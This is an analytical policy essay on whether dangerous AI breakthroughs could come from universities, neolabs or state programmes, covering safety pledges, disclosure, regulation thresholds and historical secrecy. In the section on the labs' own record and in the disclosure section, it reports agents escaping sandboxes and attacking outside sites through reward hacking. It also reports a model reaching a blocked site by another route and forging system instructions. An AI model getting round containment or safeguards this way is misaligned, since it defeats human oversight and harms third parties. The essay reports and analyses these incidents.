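Review can happen earlier, before a project is funded. At Stanford, applicants for certain AI grants had to satisfy a panel called the Ethics and Society Review before they received the money. Such panels are uncommon, and a group that already has chips could do the work without applying for a grant.

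Light review of university research has mattered little so far, because university models have been too small to be dangerous. It would matter a great deal if a method for building dangerous models needed only a few chips.

### The labs' own record

The safety-focused labs have become less strict since METR compared their policies. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have put anything lasting in its place.

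Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

The argument for such conditions depends on the fourth premise. If competitors are less careful, a careful lab that stops alone lets them take the lead. But each lab that loosens its policy for this reason also reduces the difference in care that the argument relies on.

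The labs also failed to contain some of their own models. Ding and Anderson write that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents in which models under test got past security controls and attacked outside websites. In OpenAI's case, agents escaped a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause. Reward hacking is when a system finds a way to score well without doing the task its developers intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. An Alibaba team has concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training hard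 towards an imperfect goal. If so, every developer that trains capable agents will face it, with or without a policy.

The known break-ins came from the two companies with the best grades. This does not show that they are the most careless, since they also have some of the most capable models and run some of the most demanding tests. An outsider with a better method would have to control similarly capable agents, probably with fewer people and less experience. Yet a policy, a safety team and outside testers did not prevent the break-ins, so the labs' extra care helps less than their policies suggest.

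### Why silence is weak evidence

The labs' defenders can point out that the labs responded as careful companies would. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated the incidents and published their findings, though no general federal rule required it. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. However, Colville notes that Hugging Face told the public about the break-in there before OpenAI did.

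Chinese developers have reported no comparable break-ins. Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI, reviewed their 2026 technical papers. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all described agents that used network access to look for answers outside a test. DeepSeek's model was denied access to the code-sharing site GitHub but reached it by another route. It also tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking another company.

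Chinese rules require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so a worse case could stay hidden. Outside testers' findings on Kimi K3 suggest that the papers leave things out. Moonshot wrote about crashes during training but did not mention that K3 tended to leave its sandbox to look for answers. The model then broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

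If a developer rarely discloses incidents, its silence is only weak evidence that it has had none. Suppose half of all developers with capable agents have had a serious incident, and that an open developer would disclose one 80% of the time and a secretive developer 10% of the time. After hearing nothing, an observer should put the chance of an incident at about 17% for the open developer (0.1 / 0.6) and 47% for the secretive one (0.45 / 0.95), which is barely below the starting estimate of 50%. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any neolab that has no product and tells the public little about its tests.

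### The unilateralist's curse

Outside developers could be as careful as the labs and still add to the danger, because there are so many of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person judges in good faith whether the action would do more good than harm, but any of them may be mistaken. Since it takes only one person to go ahead, the result depends on whoever is most optimistic, even if all the others judge correctly.

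Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of recklessly going ahead with a dangerous project. The chance that at least one of n developers does so is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 23% for five developers and 92% for fifty. For fifty developers to be as safe as the five, each would need a chance of about 0.5%. In other words, the outsiders would have to be about ten times as careful as the labs just to make up for their numbers.

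The developers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, though. Researchers move between companies and read the same papers, and the companies raise money from the same investors. If the developers all made the same judgement every time, the chance would stay at 5% however many of them there were.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that one time in ten, a wave of enthusiasm or rivalry makes each developer 41% likely to go ahead, and that each is 1% likely to do so the rest of the time. The average is still 5%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 14% for five developers and 46% for fifty. Shared influences halve the risk from fifty developers, but that risk is still more than three times the risk from five.

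These figures don't account for rivalry. If one developer goes ahead, others may feel they have to follow, so a single bad judgement could lead to five reckless projects. But a developer that publishes a convincing warning may stop many others at once.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement as well as their own, for example by talking to the others or accepting a majority view. Five frontier labs could do this because they know who the others are, but fifty small groups may not know that anyone else has made the same discovery.

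The developers that matter are those able to build the dangerous system. If that takes a frontier-sized cluster, there may be only about five, wherever the idea came from. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, it would not be enough for them to be extremely careful on average.

### One discovery in three places

Suppose someone finds a way to train a model as capable as today's best with a hundredth of the compute. The discoverer might be a frontier lab in a close race, a five-person university group or a cautious start-up. Who finds it would affect how soon a full-size model is built, who tests it and how many others get the method.

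The frontier lab could train a full-size model within months, or sooner if it used only part of the saving. Its staff would test the model for dangerous abilities, and outside experts might too. An employee who disagreed with the company could go to the press. The lab would probably keep the method secret, which would give the rest of the world some time. But it would believe that a competitor was close behind, and its policy might no longer require it to stop. If its agents broke out of a test, people would probably find out, though perhaps only after the agents had reached someone else's computers.

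The university group would have too few chips to train the full-size model, so it would train a small one. The small model would probably show no dangerous abilities, and nobody in the group would have the job of looking for them. The researchers would post the paper and the code because they need publications to get jobs, and no review board would have to approve the release. Safety researchers would learn of the method when it was posted, which is an advantage over a secret project. But reckless developers would learn of it too, and the group could not withdraw it.

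The start-up could keep the method secret and study it for a year before building anything large. This would be the safest of the three cases if the founders kept to the plan and the secret held. But they might disagree, run short of money or sell the company, and without a published policy the new owners would have no promise to keep. An engineer could also take the idea to a competitor, in which case the start-up's caution would no longer protect anyone.

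## State programmes as a source

A government can give an idea a large share of the country's compute, order everyone involved to keep it secret, and continue for years without selling or publishing anything. By contrast, a university group or start-up that finds a dangerous method usually lacks the chips to use it at full scale, and it tends to publish or sell what it has, so other people soon know about it.

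A state programme can use a breakthrough made elsewhere. Officials can read published papers, steal a method, or call on a domestic company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. A state programme may have only about a 5% chance of being first to demonstrate the next breakthrough, but it has a better chance of being first to build a large system based on someone else's breakthrough.

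### China's other routes to general AI

The fullest English-language accounts of Chinese state research beyond LLMs come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. William Hannas, who leads this work, was the CIA's senior expert on openly published Chinese sources. His team wants Washington to spend more on monitoring Chinese science, which is a reason to treat its warnings with some care.

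*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by the heads of China's main AI institutes, many of whom doubt that LLMs alone will lead to general AI. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thinks human-level AI will have to be "embodied in the world". Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses, much as nerve cells do. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including research on how neurons connect and encode information.

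To check that the scientists were acting on these doubts, the team searched for Chinese papers on LLMs and general AI, kept 63 and picked out 24 as examples. The sample shows real interest, but several of the 24 are about getting more out of LLMs, for instance through more efficient fine-tuning or better prompts.

The institute most committed to a route other than LLMs is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. Its director, Zhu Songchun, used to work on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles. He compares progress on LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. BIGAI calls its approach "small data, big task", meaning that a system learns to do many things from little data, the reverse of pre-training.

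According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, BIGAI has space for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 leading scientists trained at American and British universities. Zhu has told state bodies that the project matters as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

The state has also put a lot of computing power in Wuhan, where two groups of researchers from Beijing are trying out their ideas. One group, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and working with Huawei, has built a large model called Zidong Taichu. The other, whose chief scientist is Zhu, is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people that officials could use to test policies and monitor crowds. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang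 and Chou, 2025) puts the capacity of the city's AI Computing Center at 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10^17 operations a second. It cites a projection of 30 exaflops, 75 times as much, for the whole city in 2025.

If those operations are comparable to the ones in Nvidia's figure for the H100, the centre has the computing power of about 400 H100s and the city about 30,000. The table shows how long each would take, at peak speed, to complete some training runs people have discussed.

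| Training run | FLOP | Wuhan AI Computing Center | All of Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like method | 2 × 10^22 | 14 hours | 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 months | 31 hours |
| A frontier model of 2025 | 10^26 | 8 years | 39 days |

The real times would be longer than the last column shows, because the machines are spread over several sites and because companies and universities also use them. But a method that needs as little compute as Byrnes expects would take only a day or so at a single public centre. For a frontier-sized run, Beijing would have to clear other users off most of the city's machines or take over a company's.

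The safety provisions that Hannas and his colleagues describe rely mainly on giving an AI values. Zhu argues that adding rules to a finished LLM does not work well, and that a system should have values from the start to guide what it explores and learns. BIGAI's test of general AI therefore grades a system's values on five scales, from basic self-interest to the interests of the group, alongside its vision, language and movement. Some Western safety researchers would agree that an AI needs good goals of its own. But Hannas and his colleagues point out that this approach also suits the Communist Party, which worries that large models will undermine its rule. The Party would consider an AI that served it faithfully to be safe, but that AI could still be dangerous to others. Hannas and his colleagues mention no level of ability at which BIGAI would stop.

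When The Washington Times (2025) asked the Chinese government about its efforts to build general AI, the government replied that it had introduced ethical guidelines and regulations. State-funded scientists have also considered the danger. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that in 2021 Huang Tiejun, a former director of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, co-wrote one of China's earliest papers on the security risks of general AI.

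Analysts disagree about how much of this is national policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes general AI as a top-priority project that the State Council wrote into its "AI+" plan of August 2025, but the passages it quotes from that plan are about AI agents and foundation models. The consultancy Sinolytics disagrees, saying that the central government has not formally made general AI a policy goal, although the 2017 national plan lists the theory of general AI as a research topic. The think tank MERICS treats general AI as only a possible benefit of China's investment in robots. Zhu's own remarks don't suggest a well-run national project. Cai (2025) reported that in March 2025 he warned of "chaotic investment" and said that government agencies had a "severely inadequate understanding" of the technology.

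### The Genesis Mission

The main American programme aims instead to use AI to speed up science in general. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to McKenzie (2025), the Department of Energy hopes to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information, and semiconductors and microelectronics.

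The department will build a single platform from its supercomputers, secure cloud networks, public and private datasets, scientific foundation models and automated laboratories. In November 2025 its laboratories already had the three fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list. The fastest, El Capitan at Livermore, is used mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons, but its roughly 44,000 processors can also train AI models.

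The Genesis Mission is unlikely to produce a new kind of AI, because its researchers will mostly apply existing methods to new problems. The worry is what they could do with a method developed elsewhere, since the platform will combine chips, data and automated laboratories under a department that already runs secret programmes.

The safeguards in the published summaries mostly concern security. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission* describes a "secure, unified platform". Such security keeps foreign spies out, but it doesn't test whether a model is dangerous, and it would make it harder for outsiders to learn of a dangerous result. The legal research group LawAI sees the order as a chance to modernise oversight of "dual-use" research, which could do harm as well as good, in fields such as biotechnology. That suggests the existing oversight is not ready for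 automated laboratories.

### A weak record so far

The best argument against worrying about state laboratories is that they have produced few leading results. The Jamestown Foundation calls R1, from the privately funded DeepSeek, the first Chinese model widely seen as a frontier breakthrough. Rotary position embedding came from a private company in Shenzhen, residual networks from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and the first trillion-weight model trained with Muon from Moonshot. DeepSeek's weak safety results are a separate problem and are not evidence about state laboratories.

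BIGAI's best-known product is a virtual person called Tong Tong. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (He, 2026) reports that the institute released the third version in March 2026 and put its mind at the level of a five- or six-year-old child. The institute's engineers say that Tong Tong shows its reasoning at every step and so avoids the false statements LLMs make. The article cites no independent test. Matching a six-year-old in every respect would be remarkable, because children that age can do many things computers can't, but nobody outside the institute has shown that Tong Tong comes close.

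BIGAI is also less isolated from mainstream research than its rhetoric suggests. It lists papers at two major conferences in 2026, several of them about language models. In June 2026 the Beijing Academy of AI held a conference with a session on brain-inspired routes to the next generation of AI. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT among the participating organisations. Scientists who want to hide a new paradigm don't usually publish and meet this openly, although a government could classify one project and let scientists publish the others.

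The record is better evidence of who makes discoveries than of who uses them. Under what Beijing calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba to put the results to use at scale. The state could also take up a discovery made by a company. If DeepSeek found a much better method, Chinese officials could give it more chips or ask it to stop publishing, and the discovery would still be recorded as a private firm's.

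### How long a discovery can stay secret

Governments have kept important ideas secret for decades. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. American academics discovered the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1977 and built an industry on them, so the rest of the world went without them for only a few years. GCHQ made little use of its lead, partly because computers of the time were too slow.

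A large AI system is harder to hide than work on a cipher, because it needs a building and a power supply. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and a site that large is visible to satellites. A cluster of 1,000 would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A government could also hide a training run inside a known computing centre. Wuhan's supercomputing centre, for example, serves clients in genome sequencing and national defence from the same site.

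If a state did a frontier-sized run, outsiders would probably see the data centre but not know what was running in it. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a state when the method needs little compute. However much compute it needs, the number of people who have to keep quiet could range from a few dozen to thousands, depending on how much engineering the method involves.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

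The nearest precedent for holding back a dangerous idea comes from nuclear physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, realised that if an atom released two or more neutrons when struck by one, the reaction could sustain itself and release enormous energy. He patented the idea, and in 1936, when nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain such a reaction, he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

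Chemists in Berlin split uranium by accident in December 1938. Leo Szilard, then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing about chain reactions before Germany could benefit. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was likely to be looking for the extra neutrons released when uranium splits. In early March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected these neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to a journal and asked it to delay publication. Fermi disliked secrecy in science but went along with his colleagues.

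Joliot-Curie's team broke the silence by publishing the discovery in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's friends cabled Paris and won support in Britain for a joint ban, but in early April Joliot-Curie refused, saying the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press already knew about similar work in Washington. The Columbia physicists then released their own papers. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each atom split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look very likely. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army that the new physics might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any in use. Physicists published nearly a hundred papers on fission by the end of the year.

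This effort failed because Szilard had no authority over anyone, a handful of rival groups were weeks apart in their work, and one refusal was enough to defeat it. It is an example of the unilateralist's curse, though Joliot-Curie acted on a principle that most scientists shared.

Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940. Fermi's group had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing too many. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and the measurement stayed secret. American journals began to hold back fission papers that summer, though a paper on element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, was published in June and the British protested.

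In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons for the German nuclear project. His value was about twice Fermi's, probably because his sample was impure, and it made graphite look useless as a reactor moderator. The Germans relied instead on heavy water from Norway, which was scarce, and Allied saboteurs attacked the supply in 1943. Fermi's team started the first reactor, using graphite, in December 1942, while Germany never got a reactor to run.

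Withholding the American figure probably did not by itself keep Germany from building a bomb. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result, but the army decided that making pure enough graphite would be too expensive. In 1942 the army also concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. A published American figure might have changed the first decision by showing that the expense was worthwhile. One can claim little more than that withholding it added to Germany's difficulties and had very little downside.

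In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained much of the withheld research. If AI researchers stopped publishing, that could be a similar clue to a secret programme, but only if they had published before.

The American government was slow to use an outside idea. In October 1939 Roosevelt received a letter, drafted by Szilard and signed by Einstein, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The first grant to Columbia was $6,000, and the army did not take charge until the summer of 1942. Over the next three years the project spent about $2 billion and built a bomb. A state that finds a new AI method may lose its first years the same way, while a company already training large models would have less to set up.

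### What uranium cannot tell us about AI

In 1942, a country that fully understood fission still needed uranium and a huge industrial plant to make a bomb, whereas a country with a good AI method needs chips, which several governments already have. Withholding the idea therefore matters more in AI, because fewer obstacles remain once a country has it, but it is also harder. Szilard had to persuade a few laboratory leaders he knew not to publish, while a new AI method might interest thousands of groups, any of which could test it on rented machines.

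An error like Bothe's would be easier to catch today if the method worked at small scale, because someone with eight chips could repeat the test in a day. A method that works only at large scale is closer to the graphite case. A rival who tried it on a small model might see no benefit and drop it, while a lab that had tested it at full size kept quiet. The method itself could already be published, and the valuable secret would be that it works.

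AI companies already tend to keep their methods secret, as Szilard had to plead with other physicists to do. But they do so for commercial reasons, so they still release models built with those methods, and each release can alert rivals, as o1 did.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI accidents. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

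After Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. In the American account, both sides adopted the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

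An incident channel is most useful when something has already gone wrong and both governments want to contain it. If a Chinese company's agents broke into American computers, Beijing could say it was an accident and help shut them down. Chinese developers already have to report serious incidents to the authorities, so officials might have information to pass on. But if the accident came from a secret state project, the government would have to report its own accident and admit that the project existed, probably while its rival was deciding whether to start its own.

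## What could lower the risk, and what each measure would miss

Unlike an incident channel, other proposals would act before anything goes wrong. They include setting rules for large models, limiting chips or research, giving the careful labs a lead, and preparing for kinds of AI that nobody has built yet. Almost all of them work better against an outsider who needs a lot of compute than against one who needs very little.

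### Rules that depend on size

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

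California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law applies only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Akerman, a law firm, estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies.

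These laws bear on the fourth premise, that outside developers take less care. They make having a safety policy a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise, but only for developers that are large enough. The table compares some of the training runs discussed earlier with the two thresholds.

| Model or method | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like method | 2 × 10^22 | Below | Below |
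| DeepSeek's R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (a speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The largest runs of 2025 | More than 10^26 | Above | Above |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, but only GPT-5 is above the EU's compute threshold. An outsider with a training method a hundred times more compute-efficient could match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The Commission could still designate such a model, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

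The revenue test misses a different group. A neolab can fund a very large training run with investors' money while having no sales. In California it would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and publish basic facts about a model on release, but it would not need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which plans a single product, might not release anything for years.

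Regulation would largely miss state programmes too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as worded before the governor signed it, covers only nongovernmental developers. The EU AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, along with research and development before a product reaches the market. A university in the EU could therefore demonstrate a new method without taking on any of the Act's duties.

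In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year. But it must keep them focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" developers, so it is more likely to raise the threshold for coverage than to lower it.

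Leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP creates the opposite problem, because many more models are expected to exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI and assumed it would be split among models of different sizes as in recent years. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26. In April 2025 there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

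Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could manage. But the threshold would rise each time the leading developers trained a larger model, leaving outsiders further below it.

### Limits on computing power

Limits on compute mainly address the third premise, that an outsider could reach dangerous capability before more careful labs catch up. They would work well if the first version of a brain-like system is as inefficient as Ryan Greenblatt suggests, taking about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If governments capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, researchers would have to make the method 30 times more efficient. At the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei describes, that would take about two and a half years.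 If Byrnes is right, the system would need only a five-hundredth of the permitted compute, so the cap would make no difference.

A cap does much less to weaken the second premise, that an outsider could find the breakthrough. Barnett found that many useful methods take little compute to develop. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which he calls "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He thinks it would be only marginally better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run.

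A compute cap also restricts frontier labs more than outsiders with less compute. Suppose a frontier lab could use 10^27 FLOP and an outsider 10^25. A cap at 10^25 would limit both to the same amount. The lab could then no longer overtake the outsider by adopting its method and training a bigger model. The ability to overtake outsiders this way is the main reason to think that outside breakthroughs end up with careful developers.

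### Limits on research and publication

If researchers can make discoveries under any realistic cap, the remaining option is to restrict the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Of all the measures, this acts most directly on the second premise.

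Byrnes wants AGI to arrive later, and he agrees that the danger comes from the research. He thinks the main obstacle to AGI is a missing idea, which will come from people who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. But he calls regulating them "a hell of an ask", so unlikely to happen that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it would be a good idea. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, presumably a reference to the encryption rules of the 1990s. By his account, the restrictions were unconstitutional and failed to stop the algorithm from spreading.

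A research ban would also be hard to define. A method that learns more from less data would help a hospital with few scans of a rare disease, but it might also be a step towards the brain-like system that Byrnes fears. A ban broad enough to prevent that step would cover much ordinary science, and a narrow one would depend on officials recognising a breakthrough that the field had missed. European law gives research special protection to preserve scientific freedom, so a ban there would reverse a deliberate choice.

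Limits on publication would be less restrictive, since the research could continue. They might work for a frontier lab that knows what it has found, but a small group often can't tell from its own experiments whether a method will matter at scale, so it wouldn't know to withhold it. Secrecy would also prevent independent researchers from assessing the risk or working on making the system safe, as Byrnes points out, although he adds that if word gets out about how the new kind of AI works, progress will speed up so much that nobody has time to prepare.

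Campaigners who want to stop AGI could try persuasion instead, but Byrnes thinks their current message may backfire. They mostly attack language models, and researchers who hope to replace those models with something more powerful can do the same and claim to be on the campaigners' side. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of in the most dangerous line of work already describes it in words that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere and will convince regulators as they have convinced themselves.

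Byrnes also gives the campaigners' likely answer, which is that people warned about future AI in general terms for decades, and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems the public could see and use. He has no good reply, but he still favours teaching people about the danger from other kinds of AI. He expects this to delay AGI only slightly but to help safety research.

### Keeping careful labs ahead

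The hope that careful people could build powerful AI first is older than the current labs' safety policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) says that people worried about safety founded the leading AI companies. It speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, so that they could take their time checking their work instead of racing. The founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic ended any such hope.

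A lead still has some value, because a group that is far ahead could keep its algorithms secret and spend its lead on careful step-by-step testing. Byrnes calls this "burning" the lead. He thinks it would smooth the arrival of superintelligence by months at best, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it. It also depends on the leader being careful, and the labs have loosened their promises to pause.

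A lab could monitor outside work cheaply, with a small team that reads new papers, rebuilds the promising methods and tests each one at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows. This would shorten the time between an outsider's first demonstration and the labs' response. It would not reveal a secret project, and a lab that confirmed an outsider's method was powerful would have a strong reason to build a large system with it as soon as possible. Monitoring would therefore make it less likely that an outsider builds a dangerous system first, but would do less to reduce the chance that someone builds one.

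The labs could reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance what to do about an alarming discovery, but competition law makes them wary. Byrnes would like governments to announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust rules. The companies might want that assurance because in September 2026 four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI development (NPR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026).

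### The danger of relying on a few labs

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that keeping frontier research inside a few labs is itself a danger. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what research they may pursue.

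Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. The decision bothers him less than the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he respects many of the people who run the labs.

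He also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes, whereas a secretive lab has only its own staff to correct it. His argument gets some support from 2026, when Hugging Face, an outside company, told the public about OpenAI's runaway agents before OpenAI did. However, people in those fields also learned from accidents that killed a limited number of people. Openness is a weaker safeguard against a mistake that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it.

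Konwinski wants a "research commons", funded by public and charitable money, that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets, but thinks having fewer resources could lead its members to new architectures that the labs overlook. If he is right, the commons would make an outside breakthrough more likely. It would also bring outside researchers into one institution, whose managers would know who they are and control the chips they use. The managers could therefore require a safety review before a large experiment, which nobody can require of a group working alone with rented hardware. His essay does not propose this requirement.

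### Preparing for other kinds of AI

Safety researchers can study AI designs other than language models. This requires no restrictions on anyone, and it would reduce the harm from a breakthrough whoever made it. Byrnes argues that the work has to happen while the next kind of AI still looks irrelevant, because he expects very little time between that stage and superintelligence. Researchers can start by studying brains, as he does.

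He says few people are doing this work. He once opened the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, at random and had to scroll past 20 posts to find one that neither concerned language models nor assumed that they would grow into superintelligence. One visit is weak evidence, but it fits his view that nearly the whole field shares that assumption.

Some safety methods for language models might fail on a system that keeps learning. Such a system could lack a dangerous skill when tested before release and learn it a month later. Byrnes also doubts that people could rely on the new AI to help make itself safe. He thinks that by the time it was good enough to help, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task, because the developers would already be close to doing so.

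This preparation could be for the wrong design. Even if something very different from language models comes next, Greenblatt does not think a brain-like system is the most likely successor. Some precautions, such as secure test environments, should carry over to almost any design, but methods for giving a brain-like system good motives might be useless for other designs. The research could also help people build the system it is meant to guard against, because an explanation of how the brain learns would be valuable to anyone trying to copy it.

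The groups doing the work are easiest to contact when they are few and well known. Clark reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, that about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The signatories included SSI's chief executive and people at Thinking Machines, so at least two neolabs are already part of the discussion. University researchers who test toy models are much harder to reach, because there are thousands of them and most have no reason to think their work is dangerous.

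### Would slowing the leaders help outsiders?

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. Its chief executive, Amodei, has spoken of gaining an extra year or two to work on making AI safe, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

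Smaller companies object that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and a freeze would keep it there. The worry about outside breakthroughs arises in the opposite case, when only the leaders slow down.

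If the leaders stopped entirely, followers six months behind would catch up in six months at their usual pace, in a year at half that pace, and in two years at a quarter of it. A pause as long as Amodei has in mind would therefore preserve the leaders' advantage only if the followers lost more than half their speed during a one-year pause, or more than three-quarters during a two-year one. Otherwise, the next dangerous ability might first appear at a less careful developer. President Trump makes a similar argument about countries, saying that only China would be happy about an American slowdown.

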